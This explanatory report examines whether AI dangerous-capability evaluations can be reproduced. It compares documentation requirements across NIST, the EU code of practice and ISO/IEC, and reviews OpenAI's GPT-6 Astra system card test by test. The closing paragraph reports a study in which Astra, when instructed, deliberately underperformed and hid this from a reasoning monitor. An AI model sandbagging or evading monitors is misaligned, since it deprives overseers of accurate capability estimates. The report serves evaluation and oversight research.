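| Safeguards on or off | General, 4.1(b) | Named, N C.1.2 | General*, environment requirements | General, 7.3(1)(d) |
| System prompt | General, 4.1(b) | General, N C.3 | General*, test case specification | Named, 7.1(4)(d) |
| Scaffold | General, 4.1(b) | Named, 2.1 | General*, environment requirements | General, 7.3(1)(e) |
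| Tools and internet access | General, 4.1(b) | Named, 2.1 | General*, environment requirements | General, 7.3(1)(e) |
| Token budget | General, 4.1(b) | Named, 2.1 | General*, test plan | General, 7.3(1)(e) |
| Time limit for the model | General, 4.1(b) | Named, 2.1 | General*, test plan | General, 7.3(1)(e) |
| Number of attempts | General, 4.1(b) | Named, 2.1 | General*, test plan | General, 7.3(1)(e) |
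| Scoring rule | General, 4.1(b) | Named, 2.1 | General*, test case specification | Named, 7.3(1)(e) |
| Grader and its validation | Named for the grader only, 4.1(b) | Named for the grader only, N C.3 | General*, test case specification | General, 7.3(1)(e) |
| Elicitation effort | General, 4.1(c) | Named, N C.1.2 | Absent* | Named, 7.3(1)(e) and (g) |
| Exclusions | General, 4.1(b) | General, N C.4 | General*, completion report | General, 7.3(1)(e) |
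| Uncertainty of the score | General, 4.1(c) | Named, 3.1 | Absent* | General, 7.3(1) |
| Transcripts | Absent | Named, 3.2 | General*, actual results | Named, 7.3(1)(f) |
| Environment image | General, 4.1(b) | General, N C.3 | General*, environment requirements | General, Glossary |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. For example, NIST's documentation list includes "prompts", which a generous reader would count as naming the system prompt.

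Only the NIST AI 800-2 column includes the number of attempts, which is the only setting that differs between Ada and Ben. On a strict reading, "enough detail to reproduce it" also covers this number. But Ada may not think of one attempt as a setting, since people seldom record that they did something only once.

That column has 12 named items, compared with five for the EU code, one for NIST AI 800-1 and none for ISO/IEC. The EU code has more legal weight than NIST's guidance, but it covers two-thirds of the items only in general phrases.

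#### When a named item isn't the right one

Even when the guidance names an item to document, the entry may not tell a second tester what they need. Under Measure 7.1 of the code, companies give the AI Office the system prompt as part of a description of how they intend the model to operate. But testers often write their own system prompt, for example to tell the model that it is in a hacking exercise. If Ben used the company's official prompt but the company had tested with another, he could follow the Model Report exactly and get a different score.

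Some general phrases also give testers more guidance than others. Measure 7.3 refers companies to the code's appendix on elicitation, which mentions scaffolds, tools and computation, so a careful company would probably describe all three. ISO/IEC's phrase "test plan" doesn't indicate that a tester should include these details.

NIST's general phrase has to cover several versions of a model. NIST recommends testing a model during training, after training, and once it is part of a larger product. A developer that did all this would have at least three sets of results under one model name.

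#### Exclusions and environment images

Testers often leave out some attempts or tasks, and none of the guidance names exclusions as something to record. Suppose the model refuses 5 of Ada's 20 tasks and solves 6 of the rest. If she counts refusals as failures, its score is 6 out of 20, or 30%. If she leaves them out because refusals don't measure ability, its score is 6 out of 15, or 40%. Both rules are defensible. The first measures what a user would get from the model as released, and the second is closer to measuring what the model can do.

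The Network's advice to document problems comes closest to covering this, but an evaluator who drops five refusals may not see them as a problem.

An environment image is a saved copy of the machines, files and software on which a task runs. Testers of cyber abilities need one because a task may depend on a flaw in a particular version of a program. If Ben rebuilds Ada's tasks from a written description a year later and installs current versions of the programs, some of the flaws may be gone. If this made two tasks impossible, the expected one-attempt score would fall from 30% to 27% with no change in the model.

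The code's glossary lists test code and a description of the environment as optional evidence of reproducibility. This comes close to asking for an image of the environment, but even a careful description isn't a copy. The glossary also lists "disclosure of environmental parameters used" as possible evidence that a result is accurate within the test.

### Chance or a real difference?

Suppose Ada and Ben discover that they used different scoring rules. To find out whether their tests differed in any other way, they drop the best-of-five rule and each run the model ten times on the same task. The model succeeds 3 times for Ada and 6 times for Ben.

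Ben's success rate is twice Ada's, but the numbers are too small to show a real difference. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check. It starts from the total, 9 successes in 20 attempts, and assumes that both testers' attempts had the same chance of success. The probability that exactly *x* of the 9 successes are Ada's is then

P(*x*) = C(10, *x*) × C(10, 9 − *x*) / C(20, 9).

For *x* = 3 this is 25,200/167,960, or 15%. Adding every split that is at least as uneven, in either direction, gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.37. So if there were no real difference between the two set-ups, chance would still produce a gap this large or larger 37% of the time. (Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview also scored 3 and 6 out of 10. The chance of "about a quarter" given for them earlier is lower because that calculation did not fix the total number of successes at nine.)

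The result doesn't prove that the set-ups are equivalent either. The 95% confidence interval for Ben's advantage runs from −12 to +60 percentage points, using Newcombe's method. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, Ada and Ben would each need about 40 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Now suppose the records give only the percentages, 30% and 60%. A reader can't tell which of these cases applies:

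| Ada | Ben | Two-sided *p*-value | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | About 0.37 | Chance could easily explain the gap |
| 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Below 0.001 | Something in the set-ups probably differs |

In the first case, Ada and Ben should start by making more attempts. In the second, they should compare their scaffolds, environments and copies of the model. Without the number of runs, nobody can decide how to investigate the disagreement or settle it.

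### Recording a setting and fixing it

Guidance can ask testers to record a setting, by writing down the value they used, or to fix it, by agreeing on a value before anyone starts. These requirements solve different problems, because testers who only record a setting may still use different values.

If Ada and Ben had recorded all fifteen items, a reader could have found within minutes that the 53-point gap came from the number of attempts. The reader could also have used Ben's first attempt at each task to calculate his score under Ada's rule, but could not have calculated Ada's score under Ben's rule because she never made the other 80 attempts.

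Other settings are harder to adjust for afterwards. Readers can use the transcripts to estimate the score for a smaller token budget, but not for a larger one or a different scaffold. In those cases the record shows a likely cause of the different results, but someone has to rerun the test to confirm it.

If Ada and Ben had followed a shared protocol with five attempts per task, the same token budget and the same scoring rule, their expected scores would have been the same. Their actual scores could still differ by chance. With identical settings and one attempt per task, their totals would differ by three or more tasks in about 40% of comparisons, so the protocol would also have to specify how large a gap they would accept.

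None of the guidance sets a specific token budget or number of attempts. The Network comes closest to a shared protocol by asking testers to score every model the same way, but it allows more freedom in how the model generates its answers. The number of attempts is part of both, since each attempt generates an answer and the best-of-five rule is part of the scoring. Ada and Ben could therefore read the same advice and disagree about whether they had to use the same number of attempts.

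### The case for flexible wording

NIST and the EU code both cite rapid changes in testing methods as a reason for flexibility. The code's signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, so that the text stays useful as AI develops.

A company that used only the settings in a fixed, agreed protocol might fall short of the code. Signatories must use elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A protocol that many companies had agreed on would usually be best practice at most.

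Fixed settings can also understate what a model can do. Suppose Ada and Ben agree on one attempt per task. Both report a success rate of about 30%, so their test looks reliable. But an attacker who can make five attempts has an 83% chance of success on any task. Similarly, a low token budget would have hidden the takeovers on UK AISI's network range.

A shared protocol improves precision (agreement between results) but not necessarily trueness (closeness to the right value), as ISO's accuracy standard defines those terms. If every laboratory uses the same weak scaffold, their results all have the same bias, and comparing them will not reveal it.

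The right number of attempts may also depend on the threat. An attacker whose first failure will set off an alarm has one chance, so Ada's score is the better guide. Ben's test is closer to the situation of an attacker who can try many poorly defended companies.

Fixed requirements could also exclude small evaluators. The Network leaves open whether versions of a test that need less computing power count as good practice. If a protocol required 50 million tokens per attempt and 40 attempts per task, some independent testers would have to drop out, and fewer people could check the companies' results.

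### The case against it

Flexible wording makes it easy to choose a convenient result. Suppose the true success rate on Ada's test is 30%, and a developer runs it ten times but reports only the lowest score. That score would average about 15%. Even if the developer described the chosen run accurately, including its prompts, a second tester would typically get a score about twice as high. The code's requirement to report all relevant results should prevent this, but NIST's documentation list doesn't specifically include the results of every run.

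General phrases are also hard to enforce. If Ada leaves out the number of attempts, she can say she thought her description was detailed enough, and an official who disagrees can't cite a specific requirement she missed. This vagueness mostly hurts the second tester, since Ada knows what she did.

Flexible wording also makes it hard to decide how much caution is enough. NIST's guidance and the code both call for companies to leave a safety margin for errors in their assessment. NIST suggests a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, and signatories of the code have to allow for the possibility that their tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities. If the threshold is 50% of tasks, Ada's 30% leaves a margin of 20 percentage points, but four more attempts per task would raise the score to 83%.

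The speed of change is a good argument against setting one token budget in a standard that takes years to revise, but a weaker one against shared protocols, which testers can update. The Network already recommends version numbers for tests, with a new major version for a significant change of design, a minor version for smaller additions and adjustments, and a patch for a bug fix. Testers could number a protocol the same way and replace it every year. Results from versions 1 and 2 would not be directly comparable, but everyone would know which version each tester had used.

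None of the arguments for flexibility justifies leaving a setting out of the record. Ada might have good reasons for making one attempt instead of five, but writing down "one attempt" would take little effort and wouldn't limit her choice of method.

Testers can also combine the two approaches. Ada and Ben could each run a fixed baseline, then use whatever methods they thought would get the best performance from the model. If their baseline scores agreed, their environments and graders would probably be sound, and a gap between their best scores would most likely come from elicitation. Otherwise, they would know to look for a fault in their setups before arguing about what the model can do.

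UK AISI reported a cost of roughly $10 per attempt for its cyber tasks. At that rate, a baseline of 20 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $1,000. A baseline for a long simulated attack or a test with human participants would cost much more.

### What an experiment with people has to record

Uplift studies test a person and a model together because, as NIST points out, many tasks can't be divided simply between the two. The record therefore has to describe the people and their circumstances as well as the model.

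*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups worked on laboratory tasks that together model a workflow for producing a virus from its genetic material.

The main measure was how many participants completed the core workflow. Four participants (5.2%) completed it with language models and five (6.6%) without. On one individual task, growing cells in culture, the group with models had a higher success rate, 68.8% against 55.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

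Two teams could summarize the same data differently. One could report that the models gave no help with the complete workflow, while the other could report that they raised success at cell culture by 13.5 percentage points. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, so readers can check which measure they chose as their main one. Without that record, a team could pick whichever measure suited its argument.

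The size of the trial also limits the conclusion. A standard calculation shows that, with about 76 people in each group, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to more than 20%. A second team could easily find seven completions with models and three without, which would look like a reversal but could still be due to chance.

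To compare its results with the first team's, the second team would need to know:

- **Who took part.** NIST gives three example profiles of attackers outside government: an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with limited expertise. Novices tell us most about the last of these.
- **What the comparison group could use.** Many search engines now show answers written by AI. If one team blocks these and the other doesn't, the second team's comparison group gets some help from a model too.
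- **Which models participants used, and how well they could use them.** A short lesson in asking good questions might change the result more than a newer model would.
- **How much time, equipment and human help they had.** A supervisor who corrects mistakes helps both groups and can hide the effect of the model.
- **Who judged success.** A judge who knows which group a participant belongs to may be more generous to one side.
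- **What happened to people who dropped out.** Suppose, to take an invented case, that 17 of 77 people with models had left early and four of the rest had succeeded. Counting everyone gives 5.2%, while leaving out the 17 gives 6.7%.

NIST covers several of these in its appendix on biological misuse. The code has companies report on uplift studies under the same general headings as a quiz, but its glossary suggests guarding against biased marking by keeping markers from knowing whose work they are judging and by reporting how often the markers agree.

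A shared protocol would help less here than in Ada and Ben's test. Two teams can agree on the tasks, the time and the models, but they can't both test the same novices, because the participants will have gained weeks of laboratory experience by the end of the first test.

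## Do the records published so far let an outsider repeat a test?

Outsiders usually can't repeat a test from the published records. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, but AI companies rarely publish enough settings for someone else to copy the test they ran. For one of the main cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the public description fully covers only two of the fifteen items a second tester would want.

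### What published reports leave out

Test reports usually give more detail about what the testers measured than about the conditions they worked under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Each report could earn up to 2 points on each of nine subjects. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they did it, but 0.35 for the access and resources they had and 0.15 for integrity, which includes who selected and paid the testers.

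Only seven of the 20 reports gave any details of the testers' access or resources, and none of the seven earned full marks. The scores measure how much a report covers, so a careful test with a short write-up would score poorly. Testers also had little guidance, since Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies and found only two that called for these details. One was the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of its code of practice.

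Researchers have checked the records of chemical and biological tests more closely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and others, lists 28 criteria for reports on such benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025. The table shows the best-documented benchmark in each report.

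| Model | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

No report included an example question, full elicitation details, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and the companies could not have followed it because it came out after their reports. But two of the researchers scored most of the benchmarks separately before comparing their scores, and they invited the companies to object.

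An outsider who wants to repeat a result on the Virology Capabilities Test needs to know which version was used. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation later. But a reader who knew only the test's name and OpenAI's scores would have expected a second tester to find the two models equal.

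Companies differ most in what they report about elicitation. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight companies' publications with the elicitation requirements in Appendix 3 of the EU code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported some of their methods. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were "Not Mentioned".

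Mentioning a method is also a much lower standard than describing it well enough to copy. OpenAI wrote that it had used scaffolds, prompts and specially trained versions of GPT-5 "where relevant", but did not specify which of these it had used in each test.

#### Missing settings and missing second results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied reporting on a much larger scale in *EVALUATION CARDS*, which is separate from the similarly named EvalCards. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They flagged each combination that lacked any of a few basic settings needed to rerun the test.

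They flagged 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Tests of agents also needed a plan and a statement of limits, and all of them lacked both. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' entries for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

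These figures probably overstate the problem for dangerous-capability tests. The collection covers benchmarks of all kinds and takes some results from leaderboards, which may not have had room for the settings. A temperature setting that a company published in an appendix would count as missing if nobody copied it into the database. The case studies in *EvalCards* show that such details are often scattered across papers, code repositories and blog posts. A second tester might find settings that the database lacks, but only after a long search.

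The same project found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these, or about half. Reuel and colleagues do not account for chance, so some of these differences might disappear with more runs.

### One cyber test, item by item

A system card is a company's public report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good one to check because its tests helped lead OpenAI to conclude that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. One of those tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

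For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. It then tries to build a working attack on the unpatched version. A grader looks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw. The score for flaw *i* is

*s*ᵢ = 1 if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution,

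*s*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ / 16 otherwise,

where *d*ᵢ is the number of different signs seen across all five attempts. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws. Suppose two attempts each show six signs, four of them the same, and the other three attempts show none. The flaw scores 8/16, or 50%, although no attempt got further than 6/16.

Astra scored 100%. The table checks OpenAI's written description of the test, and its general remarks on capability tests, against the fifteen items.

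| Item | Status | What OpenAI gives, or what a second tester would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly stated | The name GPT-6 Astra, but no checkpoint |
| Safeguards on or off | Missing | Whether refusals or filters could have stopped an attempt |
| System prompt | Missing | The standing instructions |
| Scaffold | Missing | OpenAI mentions updated internal infrastructure but doesn't describe it |
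| Tools and internet access | Partly stated | The files and debugging tools, but not whether the model could go online |
| Token budget | Missing | The limit, if there was one |
| Time limit for the model | Missing | The limit, if there was one |
| Number of attempts | Stated | Five per flaw |
| Scoring rule | Stated | The full rule |
| Grader and its validation | Partly stated | A grader verifies each sign, but OpenAI doesn't describe any check of the grader |
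| Elicitation effort | Partly stated | More than one level of reasoning effort, but not which prompts or scaffolds OpenAI tried |
| Exclusions | Partly stated | All 41 flaws count, but OpenAI may have dropped or rerun some attempts |
| Uncertainty of the score | Partly stated | A warning that the score may be too high, but no margin of error |
| Transcripts | Missing | Only a short summary of one task |
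| Environment image | Partly stated | The benchmark is public, but OpenAI ran it on its own infrastructure |

The card gives two items in full and seven in part, and omits six. A second tester could get the benchmark, make five attempts at each flaw and apply the same scoring rule, but would have to build a scaffold and choose the limits. If that tester scored 85%, nobody could tell from the card whether the scaffold, the token budget or the safeguards had caused the difference from the card's score.

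The two stated items are very useful, because a perfect score over five attempts says less than it seems to about a single attempt. If the model has the same chance *p* of full success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of a perfect score is

(1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)⁴¹.

At *p* = 56% this is about one half. So a model that fails nearly half of its attempts could easily score 100%, while a tester who allowed one attempt per flaw would see the model fully succeed on only about 56% of the flaws. Astra's rate is probably higher, since it got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

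#### A repeatable test or a clean one

OpenAI warns that Astra's ExploitBench score may be inflated because the model could have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to run its own code. OpenAI apparently gave credit for this. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, a second model checks that the attack used the intended flaw. A tester who applied that rule to ExploitBench could get a lower score from the same transcripts.

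To deal with leaks, OpenAI built a private version of the test using flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. This version is better evidence of what the model can do with an unfamiliar flaw, but outsiders can't repeat it because they don't have the tasks. They can repeat only the public test, whose score OpenAI itself distrusts.

### An outside result to compare

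The virology results in the same card come much closer to a reproduction. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 55.8% on 322 of SecureBio's virology questions. SecureBio ran its Virology Capabilities Test on a pre-release checkpoint and got 57.8%.

The two figures look almost identical, but they treat refusals differently. OpenAI counts a refusal as a wrong answer in its main score. It also gives an upper bound of 63.1%, in which refusals count as correct. SecureBio leaves refused questions out. The gap between OpenAI's two figures implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions, so under SecureBio's rule OpenAI's score would be

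55.78 / (100 − 7.33) ≈ 60.2%.

The comparable scores are therefore 60.2% and 57.8%, a difference of about eight questions in 322. Chance or a small difference between checkpoints could explain it. The two testers may also have used different question sets, since Beam's developers described a version of the test with 279 questions. The result is still encouraging, because two organisations got similar scores and the card contains enough detail for a reader to put them on the same scale.

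Refusals mattered far more on a 60-question test of practical knowledge about making biological weapons. Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as correct, and OpenAI's threshold for concern is 80%. A second tester who reported only the first figure would have put the model below the threshold. OpenAI published both figures, so readers can see why it decided otherwise, but the questions are private and outsiders cannot run the test.

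### Why companies and evaluators hold details back

Some test details would help attackers. OpenAI's experts also had Astra look for flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and it found some that nobody had reported. OpenAI withholds the names of the products, their configurations and the methods of attack because some systems may still be unpatched. It could publish more once everyone has installed the fixes. Knowledge about pathogens doesn't become safe in the same way, and OpenAI has shown its detailed biological threat scenarios only to selected third parties.

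A second reason is that test questions can leak into training data. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, even a partial release is risky, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. The department suggests using the private part of a benchmark as a control. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public ones were probably in its training data.

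Reed and colleagues argue that a single example carries much less risk and that testers can black out sensitive words, such as the name of a pathogen. They also suspect that companies keep quiet about elicitation partly for commercial reasons. This is plausible, since a scaffold that gets better results in a hacking test may also make a better product.

Tests that use classified information or restricted data are the hardest for an outsider to repeat, because only people with the right clearance can do so, however good the record is. Staufer and colleagues note that OpenAI, in a 2024 system card, gave both as examples of what its tests could not cover.

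None of these reasons explains all the gaps in the ExploitBench description. A scaffold or a system prompt might be a trade secret, but a token limit, a time limit or a note that the safeguards were off would give an attacker almost no help, reveal no test questions and have little commercial value. OpenAI could add all three in a sentence. The most likely explanation is that nobody thought readers would need them.

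A company that publishes little about a test may still have detailed confidential records. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its card as a public summary of a longer internal report, and it may well have every ExploitBench setting and transcript on file. Companies that sign the EU code have to give the AI Office much more about their methods than they publish. The studies of reporting practice all relied on public documents, so they measure what outsiders can check rather than what companies know. But a company can't expect outsiders to assume that its private files are complete.

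### Who can repeat what

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists replication by other evaluators, "where feasible", among the purposes of sharing information. It favours openness by default, but says the level of detail should match the system's risks and differ between the public, trusted bodies and developers. The public should get enough detail to understand the result.

The department advises testers to include specific details even in public records. If a model grades the answers, testers should give its version and prompt and explain how far people checked its decisions. They should also specify the kind of use they had in mind, such as a user asking once or one rewording a forbidden question hundreds of times. For tests of how to get past safeguards, they should remove anything that would let a reader infer the technique, but still describe the set-up and data in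 general terms.

By that standard, OpenAI's card omits details that don't need to be secret. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, OpenAI decided that the public grader was too inaccurate and added an AI agent to check each solution. OpenAI explains the change and has sent it to the benchmark's maintainer, which is good practice. But the card doesn't name the model behind the agent or give its instructions, so a second tester who used the public grader could get a different score.

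What each group can repeat depends on the files and the model it can get:

| Group | What it can usually get | What it can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The public | System cards, public benchmarks and the released model | A public benchmark, with its own scaffold and settings |
| Trusted evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to share, such as an early checkpoint or a version that doesn't refuse | Its own tests on the same model, and the company's tests if it gets the files |
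| A regulator such as the AI Office | The confidential report, and more transcripts, data or code on request | The scoring, from transcripts, and possibly the whole test |

The cheapest check is to recompute a score from stored transcripts. Without the transcripts, an outsider who wants to check the ExploitBench result has to pay for 205 new attempts (five at each of 41 flaws) and still won't know whether OpenAI scored its own attempts correctly.

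#### What trusted evaluators add

Trusted evaluators get much more access to the model. SecureBio had several versions of Astra, including one with OpenAI's refusal training removed, and tested the model's abilities with the production filters off. But the evaluators in OpenAI's card mostly ran their own tests, which can show whether a broad conclusion holds up but not whether OpenAI's particular scores would.

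Two of the cyber results show the limits of this. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra built a working attack in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release, which had security features that the first target lacked. The security company Irregular ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

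These results may be consistent. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular's tests had no public internet access, and OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently. Readers can't tell whether the results are consistent because OpenAI has not named its target, but an evaluator with both sets of files probably could.

Reed and colleagues propose that a company publish what it safely can about its elicitation and give the rest to an independent third party, which would then state publicly whether the elicitation followed good practice. This statement would help readers decide whether to believe a low score. It would be stronger if the third party had also rerun part of the test, because someone who only reads a description of a scaffold can miss a bug in its code.

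### Barriers that better records would not remove

A second tester may not be able to get the version of the model that the first one used. SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints, which the public can't obtain. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from the scores it published at launch.

Access to a model without safeguards is even harder to get. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that only a group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work at first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of a single model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so an outsider who ran a cyber test on it would mostly be testing those safeguards.

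Outside testers may also get less complete logs. During UK AISI's tests of Astra, the interface often failed to return summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. UK AISI also had limited time and could not finish its agent-based tests of how easily people can monitor the model. Even a perfect description of OpenAI's internal set-up would not have solved either problem.

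Some tests cannot be repeated under the same conditions. When Astra found unknown flaws in a browser, OpenAI reported them to the developers. A second tester could run the same test on an old copy of the browser, but once the flaws become public, a later model may have been trained on descriptions of them. The tester could choose a new target instead, but it might be easier or harder to break into.

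A model may also deliberately perform below its ability. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. The test shows that Astra can underperform when told to, not that it would do so unprompted. But if a model did so unprompted, two testers with complete records could agree on a score that was far too low.
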